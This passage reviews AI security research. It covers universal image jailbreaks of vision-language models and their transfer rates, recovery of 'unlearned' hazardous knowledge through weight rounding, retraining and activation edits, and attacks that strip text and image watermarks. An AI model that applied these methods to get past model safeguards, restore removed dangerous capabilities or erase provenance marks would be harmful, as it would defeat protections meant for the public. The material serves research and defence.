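The account predicts that an image will transfer only between models that represent it similarly after the projector. This explains why Schaeffer's images worked on near-copies, though the theory was designed with those results in mind. If the account is right, the negative finding could stop being true in two ways. Models could come to represent pictures more similarly as they grow, as some researchers expect, or an attacker could find an image that very different models already represent similarly.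 The second seems quite possible, since any model that can read presumably represents a photograph of a stop sign in much the same way. Gupta and colleagues tested only VLMs with projectors, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that their similarity measures are enough to predict transfer.

### An image built to transfer

In February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues described an attack called UltraBreak in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. UltraBreak uses one image, built on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, for every harmful request and every target.

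UltraBreak changes the search in two ways. First, it restricts the image by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling it at each step, so that tricks that depend on exact pixels stop working, and by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting images had shapes resembling letters. Second, it relaxes the goal. Earlier searches aimed for one exact sequence of words, whereas UltraBreak rewards replies that are close to it in meaning. The restrictions alone had made the search prone to getting stuck, and the looser goal helped by making the score change more smoothly as the image changed. The attacker also sends a text instruction about how the reply should begin.

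| Requests | Target models | Success with no attack | Success with UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Five open models | 5.96% | 52.19% |
| SafeBench | The same five | 40.57% | 71.05% |
| MM-SafetyBench | The same five | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| Mixed set without the most harmful requests | GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.00% | 32.26% |
| Subset of SafeBench and AdvBench | GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
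| Subset of SafeBench and AdvBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The 52% success rate on AdvBench is stronger evidence that an attack works than the 71% on SafeBench, because the models refused nearly all the AdvBench requests without an attack. The open models already complied with two in five of the plain SafeBench requests, and one of them, LLaVA, complied with four in five.

The attack's success could come from the text instruction rather than the image. Cui and colleagues checked this on four of the five open models. On average, the attack succeeded on 25.48% of AdvBench requests with the instruction alone and 57.64% with the image added, but results varied widely by model. On LLaVA, the instruction alone succeeded 91% of the time and the image added almost nothing. On the other three, the instruction alone averaged about 4%, and adding the image raised the average to about 46%.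 An image built without restricting the search averaged only 13% on those three. So the image does transfer, and restricting the search is a large part of the reason.

This is good evidence for the conjecture about too much freedom, since a restricted search on one model succeeded where unrestricted searches on eight had failed. The letter-like shapes also fit Gupta's theory. Cui and colleagues argue that many VLMs learn to read text in pictures, so these models may interpret such shapes similarly. But no one has directly tested either explanation on these images.

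The choice of grader could also affect the results. Cui and colleagues used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. Schaeffer's team had tried a HarmBench classifier but dropped it because its labels often differed from their own. But a second grader, which scores how specific and convincing a harmful reply is from 0 to 1, showed the same pattern on the open models. On Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the average AdvBench score rose from 0.02 to 0.27.

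The commercial results are much weaker. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so UltraBreak got between five and seven more harmful replies from each of the three small models than plain requests did. Chance would not usually produce an increase that large across the three models combined. But Cui and colleagues did not report how well the text instruction works by itself on these models, and the LLaVA result shows that it can account for nearly all of the attack's success. They also removed the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being banned by the providers, so the test does not show how well the attack works on the requests that matter most.

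The attack showed no sign of working on the two larger commercial models. The success rate rose by two percentage points on GPT-5 and fell by ten on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between these models and the small one on which they built the image. In their tests on open models, building the image on a larger model improved transfer, and attacking a larger model reduced it. They lacked the resources to build an image on a model comparable in size to the commercial ones, so the explanation remains a guess.

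### Higher numbers from different tests

Several other papers report much higher success against commercial models. In most of them, the attack changes the text as well as the picture, or uses a separate picture for each request, which is not what Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

In *JailBound* (2025), Song, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 75.24% on GPT-4o, 70.06% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56.55% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up from 31.85%, 18.75% and 20.48% with no attack. These gains are large, but the attack optimises a text suffix together with the image, and the commercial results don't show how much each contributed. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that they attacked directly, the text alone raised success from 30.72% to 66.21%, and the image alone to 54.81%. The averages also include topics on which the models often complied without an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 81% of the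 plain requests for financial advice. On illegal activity, it complied with 1.03% of requests with or without the attack.

*Defense-to-Attack* (Zhao, Zheng and Ma, 2025) has the same problem. It reports success rates of 36% to 58% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where plain requests succeeded at most 5% of the time. On one test set, rewriting the text alone succeeded more than 40% of the time and the complete attack succeeded 50% to 57% of the time, so the image can have added only a modest amount.

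A claim of transfer also needs a test with an unaltered picture, because showing a model any relevant picture may change its answer. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes that test on MiniGPT-4, an open model. The attack starts from a picture generated to match the harmful request and then alters its pixels. It succeeded 45% of the time with the unaltered picture, 46% with random noise added, and 60% with the optimised picture, so three quarters of the apparent success would have happened without any optimisation. The paper also reports an average success rate of 52.3% across GPT-4o, Gemini and Baidu's ERNIE, but without the same controls, so it is hard to say how much the altered pixels contributed.

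The evidence from open models has become stronger since UltraBreak. *FORCE* (2025) attributes poor transfer to searches that rely too heavily on features peculiar to one model, and corrects for that reliance. In October 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues retested FORCE in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, using images built on Qwen3-VL-8B. It succeeded 66% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma 3 12B, two models from other developers that complied with only about 5% of plain text requests. Their own attack did about four percentage points better on each. Part of the gain over plain text could come from the presence of a picture, as with MiniGPT-4, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 60 points or more.

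Zhang and colleagues also report 41.94% on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest recent figures for capable closed models. They trained two small classifiers on each target's responses to earlier attacks, one to predict whether it would refuse an image and one to predict whether its answer would be harmful, and used both to guide the search. A real attacker could do this too, but would first have to send the closed model many suspicious images, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Schaeffer's attacker doesn't contact the target until the image is ready. The comparison figures, 17.25% and 19.71%, are for another attack, so they do not show how the models would have responded to plain requests. On GPT-5.6, the attack did especially well on privacy, financial advice and legal opinions. This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a cheap universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6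 Sol on chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

### How far the finding was reversed

Schaeffer and colleagues' account of their own search still stands, and nobody has published a test of UltraBreak on the Prismatic models they used. The broader claim, that images built with gradients transfer only between near-copies, is false for small open models. A better search overturned it after about nineteen months, as Schaeffer and colleagues had said might happen. The claim is still contested for leading closed models. UltraBreak had no visible effect on two of them, and the attacks with higher success rates either also used text or were developed using information from the target beforehand.

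For a developer deciding how closely to screen pictures, it matters less than it might seem whether gradient-based attacks carry over between models, because an attacker can do without gradients. An older attack called FigStep writes the harmful request into the picture as text. It needs a new picture for each request but no access to any model's parameters. In Cui and colleagues' SafeBench tests, FigStep succeeded 66.54% of the time on the same five open models, within five percentage points of UltraBreak, and did better than UltraBreak on two of them.

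## Knowledge said to be removed from a model

A jailbreak works because the model still holds the knowledge that its developer trained it to withhold. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. The developer picks a body of text, called the forget set, and edits the trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on that text, while preserving its other abilities. If this worked, a jailbreak could not extract the knowledge, and a developer could publish the model's parameters without releasing the dangerous things it had learned.

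Demand for unlearning came first from privacy and copyright law. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) cites the European Union's GDPR and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people ask companies to delete their personal data. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) also cites the lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI over copyrighted training data. Researchers later proposed unlearning for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For that use, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said the model should lack the ability even when someone attacks it to extract the knowledge, asks in another language or retrains it a little. The report also warned that unlearning methods are often not robust.

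Retraining from scratch without the forget set would give the right behaviour by definition, but Di Gennaro and colleagues note that it costs too much for a modern language model. Developers therefore edit the model they already have.

### How an unlearning method edits a model

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up most of its parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to each next word of the training text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, and on its own it tends to ruin the model, so most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

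L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is high while the model still predicts the forget set well. L_retain is high when the model gets worse at a second body of text, the retain set, or drifts from the original model's predictions on it. α sets the balance between the two. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent that weakens once a passage has become much less likely than it was. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values when the text is harmless.

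Researchers judge whether knowledge has been removed by testing what the model can still do. In MUSE, a widely used benchmark, the model is supposed to forget the Harry Potter novels but retain knowledge from a fan wiki about them. One test gives the model the start of a passage and scores, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matches the book. Other tests use questions about the novels and the wiki. For hazardous knowledge, the usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security. Random guessing would score 25%.

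Unlearning can look very good on these tests. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to the model Zephyr-7B. Its biology score on WMDP fell from 63.8% to 29.2%, close to guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. These scores don't establish that the model has lost the hazardous knowledge or that nobody can get it back.

### Rounding that undoes the edit

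People who run a model on their own hardware often quantise it, which means storing each weight at lower precision to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantised models after unlearning. Before unlearning, one model scored 99.8 on reproducing the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent with a retain term cut that to 13.0, slightly below the 14.3 of a comparison model that had never trained on the novels, so by this test the unlearning was complete. Quantising the model to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6.

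Rounding also lowers the original model's score, to 85.3. Relative to the original at the same precision, the share of the text that the unlearned model retained rose from 13% to about 89%, although nobody had shown it any of the novels' text in between. (Elsewhere the paper gives a score of 23.8 before rounding, instead of 13.0, for what appears to be the same model, but the increase is large either way.)

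The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantisation moves each weight w to the nearest point on a grid:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight is 1.6, a 4-bit grid has a step Δ of 0.2. Suppose unlearning lowered a weight from 0.55 to 0.52. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.75 and 2.6, which both round to 3, so both weights become 0.6 and the edit disappears. On an 8-bit grid the step is only 0.0125, so the weights become 0.55 and 0.525, and most of the edit remains. The experiment showed the same pattern, with a score of 12.4 after 8-bit rounding.

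A small edit survives if it crosses the midpoint between two grid points, and it then grows to a full step. On this grid, an edit of 0.03 would cross a midpoint about 15% of the time. But unlearning edits are usually tiny. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the common benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less, while the developers of Llama 3 8B used rates of up to 0.0003 to train it.

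Developers keep the edits small because larger ones damage the rest of the model. In the MUSE benchmark's own tests, gradient ascent with a retain term reduced the model's performance on the text it was supposed to keep by 18%, and without the term the model lost nearly all of that performance. But small edits are also easily erased by rounding. The fan-wiki score supports this explanation. Unlearning had lowered it to 33.7, and 4-bit rounding reversed that damage along with the forgetting, bringing the score back to 51.3, about the same as the rounded original's 50.5.

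Across all the methods with a retain term, the average share of supposedly removed knowledge still in the model rose from 21% to 83% after rounding, though one combination recovered only 17.9 points of the novels' text. The model trained with gradient ascent and no retain term still scored zero after rounding, but it also scored zero on everything it was meant to keep. GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, restored about as much on a set of BBC news articles.

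Restoring the forgotten text this way hardly counts as an attack. It requires no search or skill, and someone could do it by accident while compressing a downloaded model to fit on a laptop.

### Retraining that brings the answers back

Other ways to recover the knowledge take slightly more effort. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older unlearning method. Without changing the weights, they sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold by rewording a question in simple ways or putting five worked examples before it. Training the model on unrelated data, which does change the weights, restored nearly all of the lost performance.

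*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger swing. Yi-6B, an open-weight model, initially scored 78.90 on a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. After 100 successive removal requests, carried out by gradient ascent, it scored 0.00. Brief retraining on the forget set brought it back to 78.21.

That figure alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model, because retraining on the text it was supposed to have forgotten might simply teach it the text again. Comparing different retraining data is more informative. The rows give the amount of text used, relative to the size of the forget set, and the entries are the scores on the forget set after retraining.

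| Amount of text | Taken from the forget set | Taken from the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

The 65.66 reached with unrelated text doesn't prove that the model had kept the forgotten abstracts, even though that text contained none of them. Gradient ascent had also severely damaged the model's general abilities, and a model that recovers its command of English and code will predict much of any abstract correctly. Without a score for a model that never saw the forget set, nobody can tell how much of the 65.66 comes from memory. The jump in the second row is better evidence that the model had kept them, because a tenth of the forget set restored most of the score on the whole set, while the same amount of similar text did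 nothing.

### Telling suppression from loss

A model may fail to give an answer because the edit erased the information or because it only prevents the question from retrieving it. The standard tests cannot distinguish these cases, since the output is wrong in both. Two studies from 2024 were designed to tell them apart.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dealt with the problem of reteaching by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that couldn't be guessed from them. Suppose a developer removes the birthdays of 100 people. Retraining on 80 of them gives no clue to the other 20, so if the model then gets those 20 right, it must have kept them through the unlearning. This procedure recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning when applied to the unlearning methods of the time, which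 means most of the information was still in the weights.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous capabilities without teaching the model anything hazardous. They retrained unlearned models on 1,000 harmless examples from the retain set, and the capabilities came back in full for every method they tested. They also recovered knowledge without retraining, by finding the direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's internal activations and cancelling that shift while the model was running. With RMU, this brought accuracy on the hazardous questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. NPO resisted this attack better, with accuracy at 45.1%, but a model with ordinary safety training scored 50.7% under the same attack, so the extra protection from unlearning was modest.

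Some of these recoveries were partial. RMU makes a model produce gibberish when it detects a hazardous subject. Łucki and colleagues found text prefixes that restored most of the model's ability to pick the right answer but did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation. A model that can't hold a conversation is not much use as an adviser, even if it has kept the knowledge.

Attacks that barely change the weights can fail to recover knowledge that retraining brings back. Before retraining their collapsed model, Xu and colleagues tried rounding its weights to 4 bits, rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak prefix and giving five worked examples. None of these got the score above 0.03. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set then brought it to 67. A developer who ran only the earlier tests could have reported that the removal withstood four kinds of attack.

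How much the reversal weakens a claim of removal depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can recover the knowledge from an open-weight model by rounding its weights, retraining it or cancelling a direction, so the claim that the knowledge is gone is refuted as stated. Users of a hosted chatbot can only change the prompt, so its developer can still make the narrower claim that the model seldom gives the answer when asked in the usual way. That may satisfy a publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a novel, but it offers little reassurance about a model whose weights the developer plans to release.

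### Newer methods that resist rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy. Because rounding erases small edits, their method makes larger ones, but only in the parts of the model most involved in predicting the forget set. On the Harry Potter model, the method lowered the score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. But the larger edits did more harm to the model's other abilities. In one combination, its score on a truthfulness test dropped from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

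Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, explain the failure differently. They argue that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow valley of the loss landscape, so the small changes made by rounding move them out of it and undo the forgetting. Their method simulates rounding on about 0.1% of the weights during unlearning, which pushes the model towards a wider valley. It changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

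Simulated rounding alone kept the Harry Potter score at 6.2 after 4-bit quantisation, but it still removed much more than it was supposed to. The fan-wiki score ended at 32.2, while the rounded comparison model that had never trained on the novels scored 62.0. On the news articles, the full method reduced recovery without ending it. The verbatim score under AWQ fell from 33.7 to 26.0, which was still above the 14.1 measured before rounding.

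Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of 4-bit rounding and claim resistance to rounding, which their tests reasonably support. Their results don't show that the knowledge is gone. A wider valley in the loss landscape protects against small random disturbances, but an attacker who retrains the model can move the weights in a chosen direction for as long as they like.

Fang and colleagues claim more for their own method, KUDA. It finds the layers that seem to store facts and pushes the model's internal numbers for the forget set away from their original direction, while filtering out changes that would disturb retained knowledge. The results on the standard tests are impressive. On Qwen-3, a newer open-weight model, the biology score fell from 74.2% to 28.4%, while the general knowledge score fell only from 73.0% to 68.9%. They write that KUDA removed 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge stored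 in Zephyr-7B, but they calculated that percentage by combining falls in test scores, so it measures the model's answers rather than what its weights contain.

The KUDA paper's robustness analysis covers three attacks: a test of whether an outsider can tell which texts the model trained on, a prompt that emphasises key words in the question, and rounding the model's weights to 8 and 4 bits. KUDA held up well against all three, while the prompt attack recovered a good deal of the removed knowledge from a model treated with RMU. All three attacks came from earlier papers, and none involves retraining. Designers of image-classifier defences had also relied on existing attacks and been misled. Yet according to the KUDA paper's survey of the field, retraining on the retain set can restore supposedly removed information. The obvious attacks to try on KUDA are the ones Łucki and colleagues used: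 retraining on a thousand harmless examples, and searching for the direction in which the method pushes the model's activations.

Good results on the MUSE benchmark may also overstate how well an unlearning method would work on hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the forgotten material in a short extra round of training rather than in the main one. The MUSE models learned their novels and news articles in such an extra round, while hazardous knowledge is usually scattered through the main training data.

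Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting removal. Their method, which edits only the most influential weights, cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 27.8, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is needed because they retrained these models only on unrelated text and part of the retain set. They did not try the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough to restore the knowledge in their main experiments. The model also lost 14 points on the text it was meant to keep. Harsher edits produced forgetting that retraining on the forget set could not reverse, but those models had lost nearly everything else too.

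Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, reviewed unlearning for models that handle both pictures and text, and found that researchers often test a method against only one or two of the known types of attack. Their framework includes retraining, rounding, hostile prompts and several other attacks in one suite. When they evaluated ten methods in the same way, a simple older method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set tied for the best overall score.

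### Leaving the text out from the start

A developer can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge by filtering the hazardous text out before training. In a small example from the MUSE experiments, a comparison model that never trained on the Harry Potter novels scored 14.3 on reproducing them. 4-bit rounding did not raise that score (it was 13.6 afterward), because the model had not learned the novels in the first place.

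Retraining is a harder test, because an attacker can teach a filtered model the material that was filtered out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

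This claim of durability avoids the old weakness because it was tested against the attack most likely to succeed. The paper also gives the attack's budget, which was far larger than the thousand harmless examples that had undone earlier methods. Retraining a filtered model may still be possible, but the finding shows that an attacker needs a large collection of relevant text and the computing power to train on it. Someone who has already gathered that text has less need of the model.

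Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had left out. The developer has to recognise the hazardous text in advance, and Klochkov calls it a strong assumption that anyone knows which documents unwanted knowledge came from. Fang and colleagues had no filtered comparison model for WMDP because the relevant knowledge is spread so widely through the training data. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Filtering cannot help a person who asks a company to delete their data after training, which is the problem that unlearning was first meant to solve.

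## Watermarks said to survive editing

A watermark is a pattern in generated text, pictures, audio or video that people do not notice but that software with the right key can detect. Developers who watermark a model's output want the pattern to survive, but other people can remove it. An attacker has a marked text or picture and wants an equally good version that the detector will not flag. Several watermark designers have reported that editing does not produce such a version.

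### How word choices carry a mark

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a cold day that the model could call "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses thousands of such choices to leave a statistical trace.

*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known scheme, KGW. Before the model picks each token, a program feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function that divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The favoured list holds a fraction g of the vocabulary. The program slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, and the model then picks as usual. If only one token makes sense, the increase does not change the choice. The list changes at almost every step, so no single token becomes suspiciously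 common.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the list for each position in a text of T words, counts how many words were on their list, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (count − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

In a 200-word text with g = 0.25, someone writing without the key would use about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text contains 110 favoured words, z is 60 / 6.1, or about 9.8, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone paraphrases the text and 62 favoured words remain, z falls to about 2.0. Roughly one unmarked text in forty scores that high, so a teacher who acted on such a score would accuse many honest students. To avoid this, a detector might use a threshold of z = 4, which only about one unmarked text in 30,000 reaches, but it would then miss the paraphrase.

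The paraphraser did not have to replace every word. If a fifth of the 200-word text keeps its mark, those 40 words include 22 favoured ones. A quarter of the other 160 are favoured by chance, bringing the total to 62. The result also depends heavily on length. At the same density of favoured words, a paraphrase of about 830 words would reach a z of 4. A claim that a watermark survives paraphrasing can therefore hold for an essay but not for a text as short as an email.

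Designers must also choose how many earlier tokens determine each list. With one or two, a changed word disturbs few lists, but an attacker who collects a lot of output can work out which word pairs the key favours. Using five makes the key harder to work out, but each changed word then disturbs the next five lists. A variant called Unigram uses one fixed list, which makes it more robust to edits.

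Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Models normally use a random number to settle close choices between words. SynthID-Text derives that number from the key and the preceding words, without raising any word's score. The detector then checks whether the choices match the ones the key would have produced. As with KGW, the watermark is harder to detect in short passages, and in code and factual statements where only one wording is correct, because they contain few close choices.

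### What the designers tested

An image watermark usually hides a string of bits instead of favouring certain words. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that hides 48 bits. The designers first train a network, the extractor, to read hidden bits from pictures even after cropping or compression. They then adjust the last stage of an image generator until the extractor reads the same 48 bits from every picture the generator produces. A picture without the watermark matches about half of the bits by chance, and fewer than one in a million such pictures match 41 or more, so a detector can use 41 as its threshold.

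Fernandez and colleagues reported these detection rates at a stricter threshold, which should wrongly flag one ordinary picture in a billion:

| Change to the picture | Marked pictures detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Crop that keeps 10% of the picture | 84% |
| Crop to half, brighter by a factor of 1.5, JPEG compression at quality 80 | 65% |

The researchers calculated the false alarm rate from the formula for coin tosses because the rate was too small to measure directly. The edits they tested were all ones an ordinary user might make before posting a picture, and the extractor had been trained on cropping and compression. The results therefore show how well the watermark survives when nobody is trying to remove it.

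Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) made a bolder claim in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. The generators they worked with start from random noise, a long list of positive and negative numbers, and clean it up step by step into a picture. Their watermark, called PRC, replaces the random signs of those numbers with a secret code that looks just as random. To detect it, a program runs the generator backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then compares the signs with the code. The code has built-in error correction, so detection can still work when many of the estimated signs are wrong.

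Gunn and colleagues tried ten types of removal attack at various strengths and reported that none removed the mark without significantly degrading the picture. They assumed an attacker who cannot generate pictures as good as the provider's, since anyone who can has no need to remove a mark. They limited their claim to existing attacks.

### Rewriting and regenerating

The obvious way to attack a text watermark is to paraphrase the text. The designers of the early schemes tried this themselves, and *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) describes their results as mixed, because the paraphrases often left stretches of the original intact or made the writing worse.

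Zhang and colleagues used a more gradual attack. They blanked out a few tokens of a watermarked text and had a small open model with no watermark fill the gap. If a second model judged that the text was still as good an answer to the original request, they kept the change and repeated the process. An attacker can do this without the key and without knowing which scheme made the mark. The team tested the attack on news articles that Llama 2 7B had continued under three watermarking schemes.

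| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's verdict on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

All three average scores ended below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector would wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. Few detectors would be set to allow so many false alarms, and one set to allow fewer would be easier to evade. GPT-4, which played no part in the attack, judged the quality of the texts. The quality score runs from −1, if GPT-4 always strongly preferred the marked original, to +1, if it always strongly preferred the altered text. By this measure, the attack did little visible harm to quality, but the scores may understate the harm because they cover only texts on which the attack succeeded and count a mild preference for the original as zero.

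The same method also erased the Stable Signature watermark from images, with a minor loss of quality. The detection rates for cropped and compressed images are still correct, because they cover only those edits. The broader claim that the watermark survives modification now applies only to changes made by people who are not trying to remove it.

An attacker can also have an image generator redraw the picture, by adding noise and letting the generator clean it up. The generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it restores the scene but not the faint pattern that carried the mark. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (Ni, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut detection of two robust watermarks, StegaStamp and TrustMark, to below 5%, while heavy noise or compression left it at 30% to 50%. Access to the detection software made it possible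 to steer the redrawing away from the mark, which nearly eliminated detection of VINE, a newer scheme designed to withstand AI editing. The paper is a weak source (one passage seems to belong to a different paper), so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the general result agrees with 2024 experiments it cites, in which redrawing cut detection of several leading schemes from nearly 100% to about chance.

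### Why a patient editor should win

Breaking some watermarking schemes does not show that every scheme can be broken, so Zhang and colleagues tried to prove a general result. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it only has to withstand a specified list of changes. Under their theorem, strong watermarks are impossible against an attacker with two abilities.

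The attacker needs a *quality oracle*, which judges whether a changed output is still as good a response to the request, and a *perturbation oracle*, which makes small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality. Repeating those changes must also be able to turn any good response into practically any other good response within a reasonable number of steps.

To see why these are enough, consider all the good essays a model could write on some topic. A detector must rarely flag essays that people wrote without the key, so only a small share of the good essays can count as marked. The attacker starts from a marked essay, makes a small change, keeps the change if the essay is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the current essay hardly depends on the starting one. It is close to a random draw from all the good essays, so it is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker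 never has to locate the mark, and the essay doesn't have to keep its argument, as long as it would get the same grade.

A defender will find it hard to argue that the attacker lacks a quality oracle. Judging an essay is generally easier than writing one, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade the result. They expect better models to help the attacker in other ways too. In their thought experiment, a request has N good answers, and the attacker adds a condition, based on a number computed from the text, that only one answer in N is likely to meet. This leaves the model with about one acceptable answer, so it cannot vary its wording to embed a watermark. Models in late 2023 could not do the arithmetic while writing, and the actual attack does not rely on this method.

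The perturbation oracle is more open to dispute, because an attacker may not be able to get from one good output to every other through small changes. Suppose the plot of a detective story carries the watermark. An attacker who tries to change the murderer one phrase at a time will produce drafts in which the clues contradict the ending, and the judge will reject them, so the attacker can change the wording but not the plot. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs a large connected set of good outputs, since a request with a single correct answer leaves no room for a mark. This reply covers requests with one answer but not the detective story, because the model can choose any plot before it starts writing, while the attacker has to get from one plot to another through drafts the judge accepts. An attacker could rewrite whole chapters at a time, but would need a more capable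 model to do it.

The theorem also doesn't give a fixed number of steps, because that depends on how quickly the changes spread through the set of good outputs. Its result is more useful to an attacker who wants any good essay than to one who needs to preserve the exact meaning of a particular document.

Kerner and colleagues report that their image watermark, BitMark, withstood the attack from *Watermarks in the Sand*. BitMark is designed for a generator that builds pictures bit by bit, and it favours certain short sequences of bits much as KGW favours certain words. The designers also tested it against redrawing and against an attack they built to flip its bits, which is more than many designers do. Their result does not contradict the theorem, because an attack can fail when its changes are too clumsy or too few to reach the unmarked pictures, and another attacker may find better changes.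 For now, though, the finding that a serious attack failed to remove BitMark still stands. BitMark's purpose is also less demanding than catching forgers, since its designers mainly want developers to be able to keep their own generated pictures out of future training data.

### When half the bits are wrong

The theorem does not say how much damage a given watermark can take. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, who include three of the researchers behind the theorem, found an exact limit for watermarks that hide a secret string of symbols, as PRC does. If each symbol can take q values, no detector can reliably recognise the string once an attacker can change more than a fraction

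1 − 1/q

of the symbols, each independently of the others. For bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half.

This limit exists because an attacker can replace every bit with the result of a coin toss. About half the bits stay the same by luck, but the new string contains no trace of the old one, so a detector that flagged it would have to flag random strings as well. Tolerating false alarms hardly helps, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of random strings will miss about 99% of marked strings corrupted this way. Francati and colleagues show how to build codes that work below the limit, so it cannot be lowered.

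Francati and colleagues cropped and resized pictures carrying the PRC watermark. The pictures looked essentially the same, but about half the signs in the recovered noise were wrong, presumably because every part of the picture had moved relative to the grid that the detector reads. The software could no longer decode the watermark. That failure alone would be weak evidence of removal, because Gunn and colleagues had warned that their decoder, which recovers a hidden message, fails sooner than their detector, which only checks for a mark. The error rate is much stronger evidence, since signs that are wrong about half the time give a detector almost no information.

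This reverses much of the PRC claim. An attack that needed no search and no knowledge of the key removed, without visible damage, a mark that had withstood ten kinds of attack. The Stable Signature, whose extractor was trained on crops, still identified 84% of pictures after cropping removed nine tenths of their area. A PRC detector could perhaps try many crops and sizes until the grid lined up again, but this would take more computing and make a false alarm more likely. Text watermarks are somewhat sturdier in this respect, as Francati and colleagues note, because removing them usually takes extensive edits that change the content.

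### Marks for people who don't remove them

Many supporters of watermarking accept that a determined person can remove a mark, but argue that most people won't bother. A student who pastes an essay straight from a chatbot, for example, leaves the mark intact. Zhang and colleagues themselves say weak watermarks are still useful for keeping AI output out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation harder.

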